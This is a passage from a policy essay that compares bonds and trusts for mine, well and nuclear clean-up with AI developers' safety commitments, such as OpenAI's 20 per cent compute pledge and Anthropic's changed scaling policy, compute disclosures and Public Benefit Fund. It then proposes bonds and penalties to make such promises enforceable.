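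EDF Energy also had little reason to save money. The original agreement let it recover every qualifying cost of decommissioning, and officials could reject claims that fell outside the rules but not claims for wasteful work. Since 2021 the company can gain or lose up to £100 million depending on its performance. It finished defuelling the first station, Hunterston B, on time and within budget in April 2025. The station moved to a public decommissioning body a year later, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund. One success is weak evidence that the incentive works, and the incentive is worth at most about 3 per cent of the lowest cost estimate for defuelling all seven stations.

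### Hinkley Point C and the Energy Act 2008

Britain tried to avoid repeating these mistakes at new stations. Under the Energy Act 2008, the government must approve a company's funded decommissioning programme before the company begins building a nuclear station. The programme must estimate the cost of decommissioning and waste management and set out how the company will provide the money. It is an offence to build without an approved programme or to fail to follow one.

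Hinkley Point C, which EDF is building in south-west England, was the first station to go through this process. The operator must pay into an independent fund once the station generates electricity. When the government negotiated the station's guaranteed price of £92.50 per megawatt-hour (in 2012 prices), it said about £2 of this would cover decommissioning and waste.

The station should produce roughly 25 million megawatt-hours a year, so £2 on each would raise about £50 million a year. At a real return of 2 per cent, these payments would build up to about £2.5 billion over the 35 years of the price guarantee and £5.7 billion over a 60-year life. If the station closed after ten years, the fund would hold only about £550 million.

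The law therefore settles who must pay before anyone spends money on construction, but the fund still starts empty. The government will also take over the station's spent fuel and some other waste for a price that includes a charge for risk. That price is capped, so taxpayers would pay if disposal costs rose far enough. The National Audit Office advised the government to protect taxpayers when funding new stations, because estimates of nuclear liabilities tend to grow as the work approaches.

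### Germany sells the companies a release

German reactor operators had no separate fund. They recorded provisions, which are accounting entries for costs a company expects to pay later. A provision reduces reported profit but does not set any cash aside. The companies invested the money in their own businesses, mostly in power stations and other energy assets, and expected to pay for the clean-up from those assets. This resembled a coal company's self-bond and had the same weakness.

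After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. Wholesale electricity prices were also falling as wind and solar power grew, which reduced the value of the coal and gas plants that supported the provisions. E.ON, the largest reactor operator, lost about €7 billion in 2015.

In 2014, E.ON announced that it would move its nuclear and fossil-fuel plants into a separate company. Under ordinary German company law, E.ON would have stayed liable for the new company's existing debts for only five years, while the nuclear waste would need care for far longer. The government proposed to extend that liability, and E.ON decided to keep its reactors. The plan would have left the nuclear costs with a company whose main assets were losing value, even if E.ON was not trying to escape them.

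Auditors working for the government reported in 2015 that the operators held provisions of about €38 billion for work that would cost €47.5 billion at 2014 prices. Most of the bills were decades away, so the gap was not necessarily a shortfall. But whether the provisions were adequate depended on the interest rate the companies assumed and on whether they survived long enough to pay.

A government commission then proposed dividing the work between the companies and the state, and a law to do this took effect in June 2017. According to the German environment ministry's *Kostenbericht nukleare Entsorgung Deutschland 2025* (2025), the companies still have to close and dismantle their reactors and package the waste at their own expense. The state stores the waste and will eventually dispose of it, using money that the companies paid into a public fund called KENFO.

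The companies paid a basic sum of about €17.4 billion and a risk surcharge of about 35 per cent, or €6.2 billion. With interest, the total they paid in July 2017 was about €24.1 billion. Paying the surcharge released them from responsibility for later shortfalls, so the state now bears the risk that storage and disposal will cost more than expected.

Whether €6.2 billion was enough depends on how wrong the estimates were. For a bill due in 40 years, a 35 per cent surcharge makes up for a real return of about 1.2 per cent instead of the 2 per cent the planners had assumed. It would not cover a cost increase like Britain's, where the estimate for the eight stations rose 87 per cent in 16 years.

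Environmental groups argued that the companies had escaped an open-ended liability too cheaply. The companies complained that the surcharge was more than they could afford. In June 2017, a month before the payment, Germany's constitutional court struck down a separate tax on nuclear fuel, entitling the companies to refunds of more than €6 billion, about as much as the surcharge.

The critics compared the payment with the full cost of the waste, but the government also had to consider what it would have collected otherwise. Suppose the expected cost is €20 billion in today's money, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the companies fail first and the state recovers only €5 billion. By waiting, the state would collect €15.5 billion on average, so it should prefer €17 billion now, even though that is €3 billion less than the expected cost. This reasoning justifies releasing the companies for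 less than the full cost only if they are really at risk of failing. Such a release also rewards companies for having held too little security, which is a good reason to require a separate fund from the start.

KENFO has since paid several billion euros towards the state's costs while still being worth more than €20 billion, near its starting value. It invests in shares, bonds and other assets around the world, which avoids the main fault of Britain's Treasury account but exposes the fund to market losses.

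The largest uncertainty is the repository for the most dangerous waste. German law aimed for a decision on the site by 2031, but the authorities now expect it decades later. Delay gives the fund more time to grow but also means more years of temporary storage, which the released companies will not pay for.

The division of labour is sensible in other ways. The companies' staff know the reactors, and the companies should still exist over the next couple of decades, when the dismantling will happen. Waste disposal will continue into the next century, and a state is more likely than a power company to last that long. But the money for dismantling is still on the companies' balance sheets. The 2017 reforms made parent companies liable for it, which helps if a subsidiary fails but not if the whole group does.

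### The American fee for a service that never began

Under the US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, reactor owners were to pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and the Department of Energy was to start taking their spent fuel for disposal on 31 January 1998. A large reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay $8 million annually. Owners also owed a one-time fee for fuel they had used before April 1983. The purpose, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*, was to make the generators and owners of the waste bear the cost of disposal.

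The owners largely met their obligations, but the department missed the 1998 deadline because it had no repository. In 1987 Congress had told it to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the state strongly opposed. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but a new administration abandoned the project two years later. Owners continued to pay about $750 million a year.

In November 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the department to propose reducing the fee to zero. The law required the department to check regularly whether the fee was too high or too low, which it could not do without a disposal plan. Its estimates of the fund's final balance ranged from a deficit of trillions of dollars to a surplus of trillions. The department stopped charging the fee in May 2014.

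The fund has kept growing since. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the fund's accounts from 1983 to September 2025.

| Nuclear Waste Fund, 1983 to September 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Paid by commercial reactor owners | 21.8 |
| Paid for defence waste | 3.8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37.3 |
| Spent on the first repository, mainly Yucca Mountain | 7.5 |
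| Spent on other work | 4.0 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

In the 2025 financial year, the fund earned $1.9 billion from interest and gains, almost 90 times the $22 million the programme spent. Only about $2 million of that spending was for the first repository. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the remaining tasks of the fund's oversight programme as managing the investments and the contracts with reactor owners, paying for legal services and guarding the Yucca Mountain site.

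*Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that the accounting firm KPMG found the fund's financial statements fair but criticised controls over who could use the computer systems. Such an audit can establish that the money exists, but it does not test whether anyone is disposing of waste.

The contracts let owners postpone the one-time fee, with interest, until they delivered fuel to the government, and some did. In December 2025, they still owed about $2.8 billion in fees and interest, including $1.3 billion in Illinois. These owners were better protected than those who had paid in advance, because they still had the cash when the government failed to take the fuel. But the public bears the risk that one of them will be unable to pay when a repository opens.

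### Why $51 billion cannot buy a repository

Unlike a reactor owner drawing on a decommissioning trust, the Department of Energy may spend from the Nuclear Waste Fund only what Congress appropriates, normally year by year. Congress has provided almost nothing for Yucca Mountain since 2011.

Owners' payments did not make those appropriations easy. The fund holds US government securities, so the government has borrowed the money and spent it on other things. To spend a billion dollars from the fund on a repository, it must raise a billion by taxing or borrowing. Budget rules also counted the fees as general income but put repository spending under annual limits, where it competed with other programmes as if owners had paid no fees.

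An appropriation would not be enough either, because there is no licensed site. In August 2013 a different court ruling made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resume its review of Yucca Mountain with the roughly $13.5 million it had left. The NRC's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025) reports that the agency spent $376 on this work in June 2025 and had about $209,000 left. Finishing the licensing process would cost far more, and the Department of Energy would then need money from Congress to start building.

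Reactor owners sued the government for breaking its contracts and won the cost of storing the fuel themselves. By 2024 taxpayers had paid more than $10 billion in damages, and the Department of Energy expected to owe more than $30 billion in the future. None of this money comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the fund could not pay for storage at reactors, because Congress had reserved it for disposal.

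The damages come from a permanent appropriation for judgments against the government, so Congress does not have to vote on them each year. Congress does have to vote for a repository and defend the choice of site. It is therefore easier for Congress to accept the liability than to do the work, even though the liability was supposed to make the government perform.

In the 1980s, owners could have asked for an independent trustee to hold the fees and release them to the department only as it met deadlines for choosing, licensing and opening a site. If the department failed, the trustee could have refunded the money or paid another body to store the fuel. These terms would not have overcome Nevada's opposition, but they would have required the government to do some of the work before using the money. A public fund for AI safety research would need similar terms, since a developer could pay its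 full share without any research taking place.

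## OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge and later promises by AI developers

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote a fifth of its computing power to the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team it had created for this work. People who knew the team said it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

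OpenAI offered no security for its promise, which made it weaker even than its closest counterpart in mining, the self-bond.

### Reading the pledge as a lender would

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" but gave no figure for the total, so outsiders could not calculate how much it owed. Outsiders still have to estimate such totals. The best guess of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The word "secured" was also unclear, since it might cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later.

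OpenAI also did not specify the quality of the compute. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and gives safety researchers the 20 oldest, which run a third as fast as the others. The researchers have 20 per cent of the chips but less than 8 per cent of the computing power.

OpenAI described the purpose of the pledged compute in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, just after introducing the new team, it dedicated the compute to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving the new team very little. But OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, so those efforts should not have counted towards the pledge.

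OpenAI set a four-year period for the pledge but no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how to count the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or even 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases.

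OpenAI's research plan gave it some reason to start slowly. It wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then to use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work, so it might have needed most of the compute late. But if most of the promised compute is due in the final year, nobody can tell before then whether the developer will keep its promise.

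OpenAI also named nobody to measure the compute, hold it for the researchers or impose a consequence if it failed to arrive.

### How a fixed amount shrinks

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips when it makes its promise, and the number doubles every year. If it reserves 20,000 chips for safety and never adds to them, their share of the total after *t* years is

share = 20 per cent / 2^t.

The share falls to 10 per cent after one year, 5 per cent after two and 1.25 per cent after four, even though the developer has kept its promise.

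The possible readings of OpenAI's pledge give very different results for the same company. The table assumes the company has 100,000 chips throughout the first year, 200,000 throughout the second, and so on. A chip-year is one chip working for one year.

| Reading of the promise | Safety's share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total owed (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80,000 |
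| 5% of the original chips, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20,000 |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20,000 |
| 20% of all chips, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300,000 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The last reading does not fit OpenAI's words "to date" well, but even without it, the developer could owe either 20,000 or 80,000 chip-years.

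A fixed amount can be a reasonable promise. A research programme that needs 20,000 chips doesn't need more just because the company has bought more for other purposes. But the falling share matters if safety work has to grow along with the systems it studies, which seems likely when each new model is larger and more capable than the last.

A fixed amount is also easier to guarantee. A mining company that promises to refill a pit in 20 years may not yet have the money, whereas OpenAI promised a share of computing capacity it said it had already secured. It could have assigned a specific block of that capacity to safety work on the day of the announcement, much as a mining company deposits cash with a regulator.

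### What the Superalignment team received

According to Kahn, OpenAI instead gave the team compute through its regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter. The team could also ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

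This account comes from about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He gives no percentage in the posts that Kahn quotes.

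Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, which left the team without a member influential enough to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended on one executive's standing in the company, but if the shortage existed from the start, OpenAI had not arranged to deliver the compute even while Sutskever was there.

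Some of the sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Until then, the people best placed to reveal a broken promise could have lost a great deal of money by doing so.

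According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker report, the team got around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

Together these accounts are strong evidence that the team received far less than a fifth. They are weaker evidence of the exact share, because they come from journalists' sources rather than an outside check of OpenAI's computing records. They are also little help in estimating how much compute other OpenAI teams used on the same problem.

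It is also hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth, 1 or 2 per cent in the first would have been on schedule. But a company with that plan would have had good reason to keep the team it called its main research bet, and OpenAI disbanded that team in the first year.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After the resignations, the company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was moving them to other jobs. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had merged these researchers into its wider research arm.

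Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones.

Later in 2024, OpenAI wrote to US senators that its 20 per cent commitment applied to safety work across the company, not just to one team. This is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and safety work covers much more than that. A developer that uses 3 per cent of its compute to align future systems and 17 per cent to test and filter its current products would meet a 20 per cent commitment to safety but fall 17 percentage points short of a 20 per cent commitment to alignment.

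The reorganisation may still have helped the research, since safety researchers who work alongside the people building the next model may have more influence on it than a separate team would. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The new structure also makes any compute promise harder to check, because the same staff and experiments may now serve both safety and product development.

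Altman has come to describe the work more loosely. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, had adopted a responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, explained that the policy committed Anthropic to stop building AI tools if it believed their capabilities had exceeded its ability to control them.

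Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had eased the restrictions to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. If two developers are equally advanced and one pauses for six months, the other still releases a dangerous system on the same date, and the more cautious company has less money and less influence over what happens next. A pause improves safety much more when the company is well ahead, because it can use up some of its lead without letting a less careful rival overtake it.

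But the new condition removes the promise when people would most want to rely on it. Developers are likely to race hardest when their systems are becoming very capable, and several companies may then be close together. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had a significant lead, since its rivals would hold much of the evidence.

Wyoming got a priority claim from Alpha in return for not enforcing its self-bonding rules. But Anthropic had made its promise to the public, so there was no counterparty who could refuse the change or ask for something in exchange.

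The new policy relies more on published plans. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety goals, including postponed deadlines. On 5 May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase of a project called "Moonshot R&D" from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had put the resources into another safety goal, which it expected to bring greater benefits. It also said initial discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks, one idea under consideration, would be feasible within one or two years.

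That explanation is sensible, and the log lets outsiders see the delay and judge the reasons. OpenAI's 2023 announcement included nothing comparable for compute. Still, Anthropic changed the date on its own authority ten days before the deadline, whereas a reactor owner cannot make an important change to its decommissioning trust if the NRC objects.

### Six per cent of research compute, for one week

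Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on its safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the share of its AI research done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, and that the share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI.

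The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent are shares of different totals. Anthropic measured safety's share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, while OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured. If half of a company's compute goes to research, 6 per cent of research compute is 3 per cent of the total.

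Anthropic counted cautiously. According to Soni, it classified compute as capability work if the compute advanced safety and capability equally. How a developer classifies such compute can greatly change the safety share it reports. Suppose 6 per cent of a developer's research compute is purely for safety, and another 10 per cent serves both purposes equally. The developer could report 6, 11 or 16 per cent, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the shared compute as safety work. If it had promised 10 per cent, it would miss the target only if it counted none of the shared compute.

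A single week is also a short sample. If the company starts a training run that doubles its total research compute, safety's share falls from 6 to 3 per cent even if safety researchers use as many chips as before. A yearly average would be less sensitive to such swings, and harder for a company to inflate by choosing when to measure.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human experts than on chips. A company could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety while they used only a fiftieth of its compute. This is a good reason to report staffing as well as compute, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team, because the team's leader said a lack of compute was hindering the research.

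News outlets have already interpreted the figures differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that research by AI made up 12 per cent of all research compute, whereas Reuters, Infobae and Business Today report that safety made up 12 per cent of the research by AI. The second version is probably right, as three outlets agree on it.

In March 2026, several months before Anthropic published its numbers, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed measures for tracking how AI speeds up AI research. One concern was that automation might accelerate capabilities more than safety. A single figure of 6 per cent cannot show whether this is happening, but a series of figures could help. If safety's share fell from 6 to 4 per cent while total research compute doubled, safety researchers would have a third more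 compute than before, while other researchers would have slightly more than twice as much.

According to Soni, Anthropic will publish the new measures regularly. It also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, who will monitor figures like these with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. This could supply the measurement that OpenAI's pledge lacked. An evaluator could report a drop in the share to 2 per cent, but the July figure covers one week and is not a minimum that Anthropic has to maintain.

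EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety as one way a company might manage its compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a compulsory minimum, for example 25 per cent.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. This sounds more like a reclamation fund. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, more than half of what all the trusts for operating American reactors held at the end of 2024.

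Despite its size, the fund does not secure any promise of safety research. Anthropic has suggested that the fund could donate to non-profit organisations, pay particular groups of people directly and help with AI's effects on jobs. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that safety and interpretability research will stay in the business because Anthropic says the work has both commercial and public value.

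On the terms Anthropic has announced, the fund would also not be a segregated trust, because a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than an outside trustee, will hold the shares. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes it as a new entity within Anthropic. Unless the rules prevent it, the owner of such a company can replace its managers or change what it does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could also claim its ownership of the fund.

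Those creditors would probably recover little from the fund, because it will hold shares in Anthropic. If an accident involving one of Anthropic's models cut the company's value by 80 per cent, a stake worth 50 billion dollars would fall to 10 billion just when the public might need the money. The NRC protects some reactor trusts from this problem by barring them from buying the reactor owner's securities.

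Anthropic's shares are better suited to the fund's work on jobs. If AI displaces many workers, companies like Anthropic will probably have become very valuable, so the fund would have the most to give when people most needed help. It would offer much less protection against harm that also damaged the company.

The size of the fund is uncertain too. Anthropic's board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline. The company has not disclosed the baseline or explained how it will calculate each rise. If its value tripled from the baseline, the board could add 4 per cent if each rise is measured from the previous step (two steps), or 8 per cent if each is measured from the baseline (four steps).

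The National reports that shareholders must first approve the fund. Much will then depend on who controls Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a plan in the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's seven co-founders would decide by majority vote how to use a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors.

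This arrangement could help Anthropic keep expensive promises, because other shareholders would struggle to force the founders to put profit first. In the filing, the company warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. But the voting plan does not stop the founders from changing their minds, as Kydland and Prescott's sincere planner did.

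Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. The company could still make the fund much more independent, for example by appointing outside managers it cannot dismiss, limiting the fund to stated purposes and letting the fund sell Anthropic shares to buy other investments.

### OpenAI's new disclosure and the White House accord

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' progress. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company proposed that developers compare their systems by perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after its first and broadest stage of training, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argued that the industry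 urgently needed shared safety measures.

Researchers outside the company welcomed the figures, which could help if developers ever agree to limit how fast their models improve. Thezvi points out that perplexity leaves out later stages of training, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, and that differences in how companies process text make their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also measures capability, so a developer could publish it every week without revealing whether it devotes 1 per cent or 20 per cent of its compute to safety.

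The US government has not filled this gap. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National reported that the accord was billed as morally binding, and NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

The National lists four things that the accord encourages companies to do:

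- set up strong internal controls to monitor models during training;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor;
- appoint an independent committee to oversee that team and receive its reports.

None of these four commits a company to a particular amount of money, staff or compute, so a company could follow them all with a large safety programme or a very small one. An external auditor could probably measure safety's share of compute, since it would already have access to the company, but the company would first have to commit to a share and agree on what counts towards it.

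## Which features of bonds and trusts carry over to AI safety promises

Eleven arrangements for paying later costs, from Wyoming's coal mines to OpenAI's compute pledge, compare as follows.

| Case | Who held the money | When it fell due | Basis of the amount | What tested it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming coal self-bonds | The companies | On default | Regulator's estimate of the full cost | Three bankruptcies, 2015–16 | The reorganised companies, which replaced the bonds |
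| West Virginia coal pool | A state fund, with sureties behind small bonds | Bond before mining, then a tax on each ton | Rates per acre and per ton | ERP's collapse, 2020 | Unsettled; ERP went into receivership |
| Zortman-Landusky gold mines | Sureties | On default | Estimates that left out most water treatment | Pegasus's bankruptcy, 1998 | Sureties, then the public |
| Eagle gold mine | Sureties | On default | Government estimate, due for review every two years | Heap collapse, 2024 | Sureties, then Yukon's government |
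| Redwater's oil wells | The company | Only if its asset ratio fell too low | Asset values against clean-up costs | Insolvency, 2015 | Its creditors, after a court ruling |
| Texas oil wells | Sureties, or the state for cash deposits | Bond at licence renewal | Fixed sums by number of wells | Arrival of compulsory bonds, 2002 | Mostly the state |
| American reactor trusts | Outside trustees | Over the reactor's working life | Federal formula or site estimate | Market fall, 2008 | Owners, helped by the market's recovery |
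| British Energy | An outside fund, for part of the work | In regular payments | Estimates from 1996 | Request for rescue, 2002 | Taxpayers and the fund's share sales |
| German nuclear waste | The companies, then a public fund | In one payment, 2017 | Estimate plus 35 per cent | Falling power prices | The companies, with later overruns left to the state |
| US Nuclear Waste Fund | The federal government | With each kilowatt-hour sold | A fee of a tenth of a cent | Missed deadline, 1998 | Reactor owners, then taxpayers for damages |
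| OpenAI's compute pledge | OpenAI | Within four years, with no schedule | A share OpenAI chose | The team's requests for compute, 2023–24 | Nobody; the team went short |

The best-funded cases are the American reactor trusts, Germany's waste fund and the Nuclear Waste Fund. In all three, companies paid in while they could still afford to. These cases are unusual. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* argues that many financial assurance rules for energy sites in the United States, Canada and Britain are failing, and that operators save a lot of money as a result.

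Several cases don't fit this pattern. The Nuclear Waste Fund has $51 billion, but there is still no repository. Wyoming held no money behind its self-bonds, but taxpayers lost nothing because the mines were still worth owning. The Texas bonds were far too small to pay for plugging the wells, but they made operators more careful. Eagle's owner had posted a recently updated bond, and the public still had to pay. Holding money outside the company makes funding more reliable but doesn't ensure that the work gets done, and a bond can change behaviour even when it doesn't cover the full cost.

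### When the developer is rich

Most of these arrangements guard against bankruptcy. A large AI developer is more likely to break a promise because it has found a better use for the compute, but some of the same instruments would still bind it.

| Instrument | What happens if a rich developer breaks its promise |
|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The developer loses the deposit |
| Letter of credit | The bank pays, then recovers the money from the developer |
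| Surety bond | The surety pays, perhaps after a dispute, then recovers the money from the developer |
| Self-bond | A court can order payment, if the contract names a sum and somebody entitled to sue |
| Parent-company guarantee | It adds little, because the developer already has the money |
| Pooled fund | Other developers pay, unless the fund can recover the money from the one that defaulted |
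| Sinking fund in an outside trust | The trust keeps past payments, but the developer may stop making new ones |

A self-bond would work much better for AI safety promises than it did in the coal industry, because a rich developer has assets to seize. OpenAI's pledge would have been much stronger, even without collateral, if it had been a signed contract with a definite amount and a beneficiary who could sue.

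The amount of security matters more than the choice of instrument. Boyd recommends security just high enough to guarantee the obligation, because anything more ties up capital for no benefit. That amount is right for a company that may be unable to pay, but it can be too low for one that can pay and would rather default. If a developer's promised compute costs $1 billion but could earn it $1.6 billion when used for products, forfeiting a $1 billion bond still leaves the developer $600 million better off. The beneficiary could at least spend the forfeited $1 billion on safety research elsewhere.

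Like a fine, the bond must be larger still if the developer might escape paying. With an 80 per cent chance that somebody detects the breach and collects, the bond would have to exceed $2 billion.

Mining law allows penal bonds, under which a company forfeits the whole sum for any failure to perform as agreed. Boyd cites a 1983 Pennsylvania ruling that the state did not have to prove its exact losses before collecting on such a bond. Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty in a private contract if it far exceeds the likely loss, so a penal bond for AI would probably need a law authorizing it.

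A penal bond also gives the company no reason to do part of the work once it knows it will miss the target. A developer that has promised 20 per cent of its compute and can deliver only 15 would lose as much as one that delivers nothing. Splitting a $2 billion bond into 16 quarterly parts of $125 million would reduce this problem, because a developer that missed one quarter's target could still lose the later parts.

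A regulator can also charge directly for delay. In *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution*, White, Doole and colleagues (2012) model a regulator that wants money in reserve if a mining company fails and prompt repair of the land if it survives. They apply an old rule of economic policy, that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has aims. The bond provides the reserve, and a yearly tax on each hectare still damaged gives the company a reason to repair the land quickly.

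In White and colleagues' example, based on mineral-sands mining in Western Australia, the company pays an annual fee of 2.5 per cent of the bond's value. Leaving one type of land unrepaired causes A$4,000 of damage per hectare each year. For the fee to equal that damage, the bond would have to be A$160,000 per hectare, while repairs cost the company about A$6,000 per hectare. White and colleagues find the tax more efficient than the bond in most versions of their model, but only a combination of the two meets both aims.

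The AI equivalent would be a charge on each chip-year that a developer promised but did not deliver. If a chip-year earns $20,000 in product work, a charge of $25,000 makes keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it. A developer that fell 15,000 chip-years short would owe $375 million for that year. A bond would then only have to cover charges left unpaid if the developer went bankrupt.

Lenders could collect a similar charge without a new law. OMFIF's *How climate cuffs could save the planet* (2020) describes loans whose interest rate depends on a policy outcome, and counts inflation-linked government bonds among them. A government that lets inflation rise owes those lenders more, even if it is solvent and has only changed its priorities. An AI developer could borrow $10 billion on terms that add a quarter of a percentage point in any year when it misses its safety target. The lenders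 could refuse to relax those terms, a power nobody had when Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. But the penalty would be only $25 million a year, and it would go to the lenders instead of to safety research.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on research into the related problem of how employers keep workers from slacking off. It considers alternatives to bonds such as wages above the market rate and pay that rises with years of service. Both give workers something to lose without requiring a deposit from them. A government could similarly offer a developer a valuable contract and renew it only while the developer kept its promise. This would work as long as the developer valued the next renewal more than the compute it had promised.

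### Security before permission to operate

A coal company cannot dig until the regulator has accepted its bond, and Wyoming found with Alpha how hard it is to demand security later. An AI developer would similarly have to provide security before a large training run or the release of a new model. The developer would want approval and lose revenue with every week of delay, so the requirement should work well on a solvent company. But this depends on the government being able to withhold permission, and American developers need no general licence to train or release a model.

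One deposit at the start would not be enough, because a developer that has released its model no longer needs the regulator's approval. But developers release new models often, so a regulator could check the financial security again before each release, much as coal companies add a bond before opening each new block of land.

Insurers' reluctance is a weaker objection than it seems. When shipowners faced new financial security rules for oil tankers in the 1990s, Boyd recalls, there were predictions that insurance would cost seven to nine times as much or that maritime trade would stop. Shipping continued after the last deadlines passed in 1997. Insurers might well refuse to cover AI catastrophes, because they have no experience of them, whereas they had long experience of oil spills. A bond for safety effort is simpler, because the surety mainly has to judge whether the developer will go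 bankrupt.

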